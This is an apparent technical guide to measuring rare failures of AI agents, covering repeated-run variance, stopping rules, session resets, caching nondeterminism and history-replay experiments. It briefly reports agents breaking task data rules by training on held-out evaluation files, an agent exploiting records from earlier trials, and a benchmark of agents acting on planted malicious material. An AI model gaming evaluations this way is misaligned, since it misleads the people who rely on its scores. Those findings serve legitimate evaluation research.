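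The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will face. Extra attempts can't correct a bad selection of cases.

### How much repeated runs vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. It covered three models, two pieces of agent software and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a team that ran the benchmark once could have reported either score.

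Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder, and only the run that searched the folder fixed the bug. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the lower temperature also cut the success rate in one setup from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get steadier results may therefore measure a different success rate from the one customers get at a higher temperature.

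The size of the variation fits the formula above. If all 500 tasks had the same 31.4% chance of success, scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.0 points because each run used the same tasks, and some tasks are consistently easy or hard. The spread between runs therefore does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

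Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. With 500 tasks per run, that is 4,500 and 18,000 attempts. Rare failure rates vary less in absolute terms, so these figures don't carry over directly. At a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation of a 500-attempt run is at most 0.44 points. But that is nearly half the failure rate, and a run with five expected failures could easily contain two or eight.

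Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score measured how well the finished program ranked late flights above punctual ones. Scores within a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. When they compared two pairings that shared a model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimated that telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, which may be too low because they chose the widest gaps after seeing the data.

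In the same study, 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%) broke the task's data rules, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a team that kept only its best run would probably have picked one that broke the rules. Two of the six pairings had no violations in 52 runs each, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because a pairing with a true violation rate of 3.2% would have none in 52 runs 18% of the time.

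Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeated 90 safety prompts up to 100 times each. The prompts were single questions to chat models, with no tools or multi-step tasks. With three responses per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

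Repetition alone can't explain this difference, which Broadwater presents as one that shallow testing hides, because more responses make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The quick test gave half credit to answers that neither helped with a harmful request nor clearly refused it. Even allowing for this, the failure rates from the longer test imply quick scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. If the responses were independent, chance would almost never produce gaps that large, so something else probably differed between the two parts of the study.

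Fewer prompts appear flawless as the number of attempts grows. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three attempts in a row, but less than a 1% chance of passing a hundred.

### When to stop

Broadwater found that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. This is reasonable for failure rates of 8% or 20%, but not for rare failures. At a rate of 1%, 50 attempts contain no failure 61% of the time, in which case the estimate stays at zero throughout and looks settled.

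Software that stops automatically can make the same mistake. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when a Bayesian interval for the score becomes narrow enough. Across nine trials, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts with a target interval five percentage points wide. An interval that wide can't separate a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 2%. When the measured score is below 1%, the tool requires an interval five times narrower, a safeguard meant for rare successes. This safeguard helps with rare failures only if a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, because otherwise the score is near 100% and doesn't trigger it. None of the nine trials had a score low enough to trigger the safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

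Many engineers stop at the first failure, which is fine for reproducing a bug but bad for estimating its rate. If the first failure comes on attempt N, the simple estimate is 1/N. An agent with a 1% failure rate will fail on its first attempt one time in a hundred, giving an estimate of 100%. For a true failure rate p, the average estimate is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is about 4.7% when p is 1%. A first failure on attempt 100 is compatible with any rate from about 0.025% to 3.7%.

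It is better to choose a number of failures, r, in advance and continue until the r-th failure. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that if this takes N attempts, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If the tenth failure occurs on attempt 1,000, the estimate is 9/999, or 0.90%.

Some evaluators restart the count after each failure and stop after 300 clean attempts in a row. An agent with a 1% failure rate will eventually produce such a streak, after about 1,940 attempts on average, and the rule of three would then wrongly put its rate below 1%. Restarting is legitimate only if someone has changed the agent since the failure, and even then repeated rounds of repair and retesting give a bad agent several chances to pass.

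A fixed plan avoids these problems by setting the number of attempts and the number of failures allowed in advance. Each plan below has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with a 1% failure rate.

| Attempts | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% |

The shortest plan rejects a quarter of agents whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit, so the longer plans are often worth the extra attempts.

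A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every attempt while still limiting the risk of a wrong decision. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s for factory inspection. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable, 1% is not, and the tester will accept a 5% risk of rejecting an agent at the first rate or accepting one at the second. The tester tracks the probability of the results at a 1% failure rate divided by their probability at 0.1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The tester rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

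Under these rules, the test accepts an agent after 326 attempts with no failures or 581 attempts with one, and rejects it if a second failure occurs by attempt 185. Testing an agent with a 0.1% failure rate takes about 400 attempts on average, compared with 628 in the fixed plan that has similar error rates. But the test is designed for making a decision, and the number of failures divided by the number of attempts when it stops is a biased estimate of the failure rate.

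Ordinary intervals and significance tests aren't valid when a tester checks the results during a run to decide whether to stop. If a tester checks a two-arm comparison at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval keeps its coverage only if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of attempts, built so that with 95% probability they all contain the true rate, which lets the tester stop at any time.

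The choice of formula matters a great deal at low rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops when the whole interval lies above or below a limit, using an interval that extends this far on either side of the measured rate after n attempts:

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05) / (2n))

After 1,000 attempts the distance is 5.5 percentage points. Even with no failures, showing that a rate is below 1% would take about 32,000 attempts, more than a hundred times the 299 in the shortest fixed plan. The number is so large because the formula allows for as much variation as an agent that fails half the time would show, and results vary far less when failures are rare. A tester who wants to stop early should use a method based on the exact probabilities of rare-failure counts, such as Wald's test.

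## Starting each attempt from a fresh session

The attempt counts in the previous section are valid only if no attempt leaves behind anything that changes the next. Anything left behind also makes it unclear which starting conditions the measured rate applies to. A fresh session prevents both problems, but opening a new chat window clears only the visible conversation. Stored memory, account records, files and the server's caches usually remain.

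### What can carry over

The checklist gives a way to reset each layer, and something to record in case the reset is impossible or fails.

| Layer | What can carry over | Reset | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | Earlier messages, tool results and reasoning | Open a new session | Full text sent to the model at each step |
| Stored memory | Saved facts about the customer, the agent's own notes | Delete it or restore a fixed copy | Contents before and after |
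| Account and personalization | Past orders, preferences, recent activity | Use a new or restored account | Account, settings, network address |
| Files and tool state | Changed orders, leftover files, programs still running | Restore a snapshot of the database and disk | Fingerprint of the starting state, resource limits |
| Prompt cache | Stored calculations from earlier prompts | Turn it off, overwrite it or restart the server | Number of cached tokens per request |
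| Server assignment | A particular machine and its load | Fix the server where possible | Server or region, request ID, time |
| Model and software version | Updates between attempts | Pin the versions | Versions of the model, agent and serving software |

Even a new session contains text before the customer's first message. The agent's software assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and sometimes retrieved documents. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, point out that two attempts with the same request are not true repeats if this assembled text differs. A tester can check for differences by saving the whole prompt from each attempt.

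Stored memory is easy to overlook because it enters the prompt automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the programming agent Claude Code loads two kinds of memory at the start of every conversation: instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself. An agent that notes how it got around a tool error may avoid the error next time, so a real failure could stop appearing after the first few attempts.

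Memories can also change answers to unrelated questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed between 4 and 16 stored facts about a user in the prompts of 18 models. On 200 questions where some of those facts were irrelevant, the irrelevant facts distorted the median model's answers 53% of the time. On another 200, where the facts included the user's beliefs or attributes, the median model deferred to them 97% of the time. These rates are poor estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use, because a search program selected combinations of memories and questions that triggered failures. But they show that an attempt with leftover memories is a different test from one without them.

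Leftover files can make attempts fail or help the agent succeed. Exhausted disk space can make several attempts fail together, while in some internal tests at Anthropic, Claude gained an advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier trials. Microsoft (2026) warns that user names and folder names in a test environment can also skew an agent's behavior, so a folder called "refund-bug-test" should have a more neutral name.

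The computing resources available to the agent are also part of its starting state. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same model and agent software on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. If a program from one attempt is still using memory, the next attempt effectively has a tighter limit.

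### Checking that the reset worked

A tester can check most layers by planting a different marker in each during one session and looking for the markers in the next. Each marker should be a string that would never occur by accident, such as "heliotrope-4471". The tester mentions one marker in the conversation, asks the agent to remember a second, saves a third as a delivery note on the account and writes a fourth to a file. After the reset, the tester searches the next session's full prompt, the memory store, the database and the disk. Any marker found shows which layer the leak came from. Asking the agent whether it recognizes a marker is a weaker check, because the marker may be in its prompt without appearing in its answer.

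The same search should find every marker when the tester skips the reset. If it doesn't, the search is faulty, and finding no markers after a reset doesn't show that the reset worked. To catch leftovers that no marker would reveal, such as a changed price, the tester can compute a fingerprint (a short code derived from the data) of the database and disk before each attempt, leaving out anything meant to change, such as a clock. The fingerprint should be the same every time.

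The prompt cache needs its own check, because a command to clear it may not work. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how caches affect agents, found that the erase command in llama.cpp, a program for running models, reported success but left the cache intact. The researchers discovered this from the number of cached tokens that the server reported with each response. Another program, vLLM, left that number blank even while its cache was working, so they had to read the server's log instead.

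The order of the results can also reveal carry-over. If 10 failures fall at random among 1,000 consecutive attempts, the chance of at least one adjacent pair of failures is about 9%, but the chance of two or more pairs is only 0.3%. Two pairs would therefore suggest that attempts affect one another or share some disturbance, such as a server fault.

### How a web-search audit handled carry-over

When a tester can't clear a layer of state, waiting between attempts may be enough. In 2013, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues studied how much Google tailored results to each user in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, and they first had to stop one search from affecting the next. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", the second set of results included a page about whether the clothing chain had a store in Hawaii.

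They measured this effect with two browsers. One searched for a first term, waited, and then searched for a second term, while the other searched only for the second. They varied the wait and repeated the experiment 50 times with different pairs of terms. With waits under ten minutes, the browsers had about seven of ten results in common. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches for the rest of the study. Carry-over also affected users without Google accounts, so logging out would not have prevented it.

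A ten-minute wait was right for Google in 2012, but an agent's stored memory may never fade. The same method still applies. A tester can run a task both alone and after another task, lengthening the wait between the two until the results match. For rare failures, comparing something every attempt produces, such as the sequence of tool calls, is better than comparing failure counts, which could take thousands of attempts for each waiting time. Waiting is also slow. At 11 minutes per attempt, the 299 attempts needed to see a 1% failure would take more than two days on one account, and the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% failure would take about 23 days. Idle time can also change an agent's behavior, as a later section explains.

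To control several other layers, Hannak and colleagues had all their accounts run the same search at the same moment and sent every search to one Google address because different data centers returned different results. Each experiment also included a duplicate account, which had the same settings as another account and did the same things at the same time. Any difference between the two had to be noise, so the researchers could judge other differences against it. The equivalent in an agent test is to run one arm twice under two names.

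With these controls in place, they found that personalization changed 11.7% of results on average for 200 real users. Of the characteristics they tested, only the user's login status and network address had a measurable effect. An agent that searches the web may get different results for similar reasons, so the checklist includes the network address.

### Token sampling

Even after a perfect reset, attempts can differ because the software normally picks each token at random. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

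p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four possible tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last token has a probability of about 0.08% at a temperature of 0.5, 1.9% at 1, and 7.9% at 2. If that token were the start of a false refund confirmation, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 would make the failure about a hundred times as common, so a test should run at the live service's temperature.

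To pick a token, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a number and selects the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The same seed, prompt, model and arithmetic therefore give the same output. Some vendors let customers set a seed but promise only to try to make outputs repeatable, because their systems can change.

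Each attempt should have its own seed, recorded so that a failure can be replayed. If the attempts share a seed and everything else repeats exactly, 1,000 attempts at one case will all give the same result, and the measured failure rate for that case can only be 0% or 100%.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, without a random draw. The scores can still change slightly between attempts because of the rounding differences mentioned in the first section. These differences arise because the effect of rounding depends on the order of addition.

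A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a program added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the program got 102 different answers.

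When a program multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical. Thinking Machines showed that the variation in language models' output is not caused by a chip's many cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, although that is a common explanation.

The order of addition depends instead on the batch, the set of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums alone. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order. The server would give the same answer if it received exactly the same batch again, but a customer can't control how many other people are using the server.

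Such tiny changes matter most when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities in the middle of the range varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. This follows from the formula above, because at a temperature of 1, a small change δ in one token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is one half.

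Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding can also substantially affect the text at temperatures above zero. It can prevent an exact replay even with the same seed. But it probably has little effect on the rate of a rare failure that depends on one unlikely token. Raising that token's score by 0.1 would increase its probability from 0.1% to only about 0.11%.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team repeated the experiment with batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

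If "New York City" had counted as a failure, a tester would have measured a failure rate of 0.8% and might have blamed token sampling, although there was none. The rate also depends on the batch sizes during the test, so it could differ on a busier day. With batch-invariant software, this prompt would have failed either always or never, but the two continuations would still have been nearly tied, so a slightly different prompt might have gone the other way.

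### The cost of identical output

Batch-invariant software is slower because it can't always use the fastest way of dividing the work. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested a later implementation in SGLang, a program for serving models. On large jobs, its deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. It also slowed down requests that didn't need identical output, because the whole batch had to use the slower software if any request in it required deterministic output. With 11 requests running together, one such request cut the server's speed from 931 tokens per second to 415.

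Gond and colleagues' own system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast software and checks them afterwards. The check recomputes a fixed number of tokens at a time, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token differs, the system replaces it with the checked one, discards everything after it and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even on the worst of eight workloads, with every request deterministic, it had to regenerate only about 11% of tokens. They tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

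LLM-42 can make individual requests deterministic, so a team that runs its own servers could use it to replay a known failure without slowing customers' requests much. Attempts meant to estimate the live failure rate should still use the ordinary software, since that's what customers get. Someone testing a model through a vendor's service usually can't choose between the two.

### When the prompt cache changes the answer

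A prompt cache stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. Agents benefit greatly because they resend their whole history at every step. The stored results should match freshly computed ones, but their rounding may differ because the server may have calculated them in chunks of a different size. These differences can occur even when nobody else is using the server.

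*Same Request, Different Answer* measured the effect on 80 tool-use tasks, using ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. The tests ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and sent one request at a time to rule out differences from batching with other requests. With the cache off, repeated runs matched on all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities. Turning the cache on changed what the agent wrote or did on 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the combination.

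Repeated runs with the cache on also differed from each other, on 9% to 78% of tasks. The main cause was a second cache in llama.cpp, on by default, which keeps whole conversations and passes them from one run to the next. In one setup, turning it off reduced the number of tasks that differed between runs from 31 of 80 to 1. When the researchers also overwrote the remaining cache with a fixed dummy prompt before each task, runs in three different orders matched on all 205,472 tokens compared, so the variation that had looked random came entirely from what earlier tasks had left in the cache.

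The cache did not make answers noticeably better or worse overall. In 1,300 comparisons on school mathematics problems, 20 answers changed between right and wrong. The cached version was right in 13 of these and the uncached version in 7. The cache therefore raised accuracy by an estimated 0.46 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 1.15). That uncertainty is small for a model that gets one problem in ten wrong, but it is too large for measuring rare failures. If customers had a failure rate of 0.5% with the cache on, and the true effect were at the upper end of the interval, a test with the cache off would show a rate of 1.65%.

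These results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each running on a single consumer graphics card, so they don't show how often a large hosted model would change its answer. The size of the effect also depended on the software. For one model in llama.cpp, storing the weights in four bits instead of 16 raised the share of affected tasks from 37% to 83%.

In one setup, turning off all reuse tripled the average time per request, from 0.29 to 0.87 seconds, while turning off only the second cache added 5%. Testers usually can't clear a vendor's cache, but they can begin every prompt with a different random string so that it doesn't match any stored beginning. The string changes the input and removes reuse that customers would normally get, so testers should add it in every arm or none, and should not assume the resulting failure rate matches the live one.

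### Recording and randomizing what remains

The tester should log any conditions that can't be held constant. For each attempt, the log should include the settings and identifiers in the checklist, the temperature and seed, and a complete record of prompts, tool calls, results and retries. The tester can then check whether failures share a region or a software version. Those conditions would probably be impossible to reconstruct without a log.

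The order of the arms should be random. If all the fresh sessions run in the morning and all the long sessions in the afternoon, the arms will differ in server load as well as in history. A simple method is to run the attempts in pairs, one from each arm, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. Order mattered in the cache study. With llama.cpp's second cache on, 39% of tasks differed between two back-to-back runs, but 78% differed when another run came between them.

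Each attempt needs a reset even when the order is randomized. Randomizing keeps leftover state from consistently favoring one arm, but that state can still pass from one arm to the other and hide a real difference between them.

Finally, a tester should not conclude that a failure is deterministic because it repeats at temperature zero. If a case fails 20 times out of 20 while the server's load and cache stay the same, all 20 attempts may be copies of one attempt in which a wrong token narrowly outscored the right one. Likewise, 100 successes at temperature zero may be no more informative than one. The tester should repeat the case at the live temperature, with different seeds and under different server loads. If it still fails 20 times out of 20, its failure rate under those conditions is above 86% with 95% confidence. To call the failure deterministic, the tester also has to identify what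 triggers it and show that it stops when the trigger is removed. If the suspected trigger is earlier in the conversation, a fresh session can't test it, so the tester has to change the history deliberately.

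## Testing whether the conversation's history causes the failure

Suppose the shop's agent falsely confirms a refund at the end of a forty-message conversation, but handles the same request correctly every time in a fresh session. The transcript shows that the agent misread an order's status at message 12. That mistake may have caused the false confirmation, but it may be just as common in conversations that end well. To find out, engineers need to run an experiment that gives the agent the same final request after different histories.

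### Why a transcript can't show the cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure should restore the agent to that point, change only that part, and let the agent continue. The usual method is to have a person or a language model read finished transcripts and name the mistake responsible, but they argue that this can't separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure.

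ActBench is a collection of 24,000 agent runs for testing whether agents act on malicious material planted in their data. In 84.9% of the unsafe runs, the material arrived in a response from a service, not in a local file. This doesn't show that service responses are more dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified used them. After adjusting for the kind of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

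A shop that finds long histories in 80% of its failed sessions needs to know what share of its successful sessions also had long histories. Even if long sessions do fail more often, the cause could be complicated orders, since customers who place them also tend to talk for longer.

### Five arms that end in the same request

Every arm of the experiment below gives the agent the same final customer message and a copy of the shop's database as it stood when the customer sent that message. Every arm except the fresh session also keeps the customer's earlier messages and the tool results as recorded.

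| Arm | What the tester does to the history | Compare with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Removes it | Unedited replay | Something in the history matters |
| Unedited replay | Nothing | – | Baseline for the other arms |
| Short neutral replies | Replaces each of the agent's replies with "Acknowledged" | Unedited replay | The agent's replies matter, through their content or their length |
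| Long neutral replies | Replaces each reply with neutral text of the same length | Unedited replay | The content of the replies matters |
| One turn changed | Replaces a single reply | Unedited replay | That reply matters |

Comparing the short and long neutral replies with each other shows the effect of length alone.

The final request has to make sense without the history, or the fresh session will fail because the agent can't tell what is being asked. "Refund the $40 for order 1182" works, but "do the same for the other one" doesn't. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, estimated that 36.4% of follow-up messages in real chats can stand alone. If the request can't, the tester can write a self-contained version and use it in every arm, though the last message will then differ from the one in the recorded session.

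If half of the replays fail and fresh sessions almost never do, twenty attempts per arm are usually enough to show that the history matters. If the history only raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, each arm needs about 330 attempts, as calculated earlier. Replaying one recorded session shows only the effect of that session's history. Drawing conclusions about long conversations in general requires replaying a sample of them, chosen without regard to how they ended.

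### Why the unedited replay is needed

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of failing on every request, regardless of the conversation's history. A tester collects 20 recorded failures, deletes the customer's greeting from each and runs the final request again. On average, 19.8 of the 20 attempts will succeed, and the greeting will appear to have caused the failures. Unedited replays of the same sessions would succeed just as often, which would expose the mistake.

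*ReplayRCA* (2026) builds this control into its method for finding the action that caused a failure. After testing a replacement action, the software restores the same moment, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent generate a new continuation. The replacement's score is its success rate minus that of this "paired placebo".

At temperature zero, unedited replays may all be copies of one attempt, so any edit, even an irrelevant one, can change what the agent does and appear to fix the failure. Running all the arms at the live temperature reduces this problem, as does adding an arm with a harmless edit, such as a reworded greeting.

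### Single-turn and multi-turn versions of a task

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) compared giving a model everything at once with spreading it over a conversation. They split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the first message asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages say how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how quickly they melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction in one message.

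The splitting also changed the wording, so a third version listed all the pieces in a single message. Its scores averaged 95% of the original scores, which means rewording explains little of the loss. Spreading the pieces over a conversation still changes several things at once. The history is longer, the model often answers before it has enough information, and its premature answers are in the context when it tries again.

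One of their smaller experiments is closer to the arms above. After the split conversation, the simulated user restated all the pieces in one last message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 and 84.4, respectively. The last message contained the same information in both versions, so the gaps of 14 and 18 points are good evidence that the earlier conversation lowered the scores.

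The paper also measures how much results vary between runs of the same instruction. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, the 90th and 10th percentile scores still differed by about 30 points in split conversations, compared with 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o-mini in single messages. Rerunning a failed conversation unchanged will therefore often give a different result, although some of the measured variation came from the simulated user.

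### Removing the agent's own replies

Huang and colleagues describe a real chat in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

A judge model found carry-over of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. For the 96 replies in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in the conversation with filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in the 96 new answers.

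This rules out length as the main cause, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge's categories define the fault as something carried over from an earlier reply, and filler leaves almost nothing to carry over. The new answers could still contain other mistakes. The 96 cases were also chosen because they had shown the fault, so some would probably have lost it in an unedited rerun. But chance alone would be unlikely to clear all 96 unless the fault recurred in fewer than about 3% of reruns. The filler also affected at least one new answer, in which GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text".

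*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) avoided the selection problem by choosing 48 split math problems before running any model on them. Each model answered every problem twice, once with its earlier replies in the history and once with only the user's messages.

| Model | Success with its own replies | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
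| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The differences are statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout. When its own requests for more information were in the history, Mistral tended to fail by continuing to ask after the user had supplied everything. Leaving out the model's replies also shortens the history, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of length.

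### The study by Li and colleagues

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the neutral-reply and single-turn arms on a much larger scale. It tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) on 627 instructions from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summaries. All five scored 0.137 to 0.224 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a simulated user revealed the instruction in pieces.

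The researchers then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instruction, so the net effect of the models' earlier replies accounts for only a small part of that loss.

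The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, probably because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek's scores fell by 0.149. A tester who averages over different kinds of request could therefore miss a strong history effect in one of them.

To check whether the gain came from a shorter history, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations with results for both versions, the short replacements raised scores by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. The difference was −0.001, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.035. Shortening therefore doesn't explain most of the gain. But the interval is still consistent with a length effect of three or four percentage points, which is several times a failure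 rate of 1%. A history with one word repeated several hundred times is also strange, and could affect a model in ways that ordinary text of the same length would not.

In the single-turn arm, which they call "Turn Surgery", Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply and kept everything before it. They then replayed the user's later messages and had the model write new replies to them. They did this for 237 of the 977 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than it did with the full instruction. Replacing each earlier reply, one at a time, gave 1,440 usable runs.

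In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the final score. Of the 157 conversations on tasks scored right or wrong, 76 (48.4%) had at least one edit that turned failure into success. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. The position of the edited reply poorly predicted the edit's effect, so a tester can't assume that the most recent replies matter most.

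### How many reversals could selection produce?

All 157 of the conversations scored as right or wrong had ended in failure, because only failed conversations were selected. Their scores could not fall when rerun, so any random change in score would count as improvement. Li and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original recordings and report no unedited replays, so it is unclear how many of the failures would have become successes without the edits.

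The study made about six edited runs per conversation. If an unedited rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding, six unedited reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9^6), which is close to the 48.4% in the study.

A uniform 10% chance of success doesn't fit all of the researchers' results. They picked the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more, and 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result all three times. A success with a 10% chance would seldom repeat like that. But the chance of success could vary between conversations. Suppose the model always fails in half of them and succeeds half the time in the rest. Six tries would then produce at least one success in 98% of the second group, or 49% of all the conversations. And where the recorded failure was unlikely to begin with, most reruns, including the repeats, would succeed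 whatever the edit.

Split conversations varied so much in the tests by Laban and Hayashi that toss-ups like these were probably common. Selection and chance could therefore account for much of the 48.4%. Chance played some part even at temperature zero, since 17 edits gave different results when repeated. Replaying each conversation six times without edits would have shown how large that part was.

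The result for whole histories is more reliable because it includes conversations that originally succeeded. On the 1,924 right-or-wrong tasks, neutral replies turned 303 failures into successes and 195 successes into failures. If the replacement made no difference on average, these 498 changes would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

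Li and colleagues express the same counts as 50.9% of failures rescued and 14.7% of successes harmed, which makes the replacement look more useful than it was. If it had no average effect, with 249 changes in each direction, the figures would still have been 42% and 19%, because there were fewer failures than successes to start with. A tester who replays only failures can't detect the successes that the replacement harms.

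### Checking that a replay is faithful

A replay is useful only if the restored agent behaves like the original one. The tester should start from the saved prompt, because the agent's software may have shortened or summarized the history before the model received it. The time since the last message can also matter, as a fault in Claude Code's idle sessions showed (described in the next section).

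A restored copy of an agent's environment can behave differently from the live run even when its files and databases match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in a simulated tool-use environment and used fingerprints to confirm that the restored copies were identical. A fixed script, not a language model, then continued each task while tools failed at random. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but diverged from the live run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed.

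The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, so each restored copy started the stream from the beginning, while the live run continued from partway through. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp included the position in the snapshots, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

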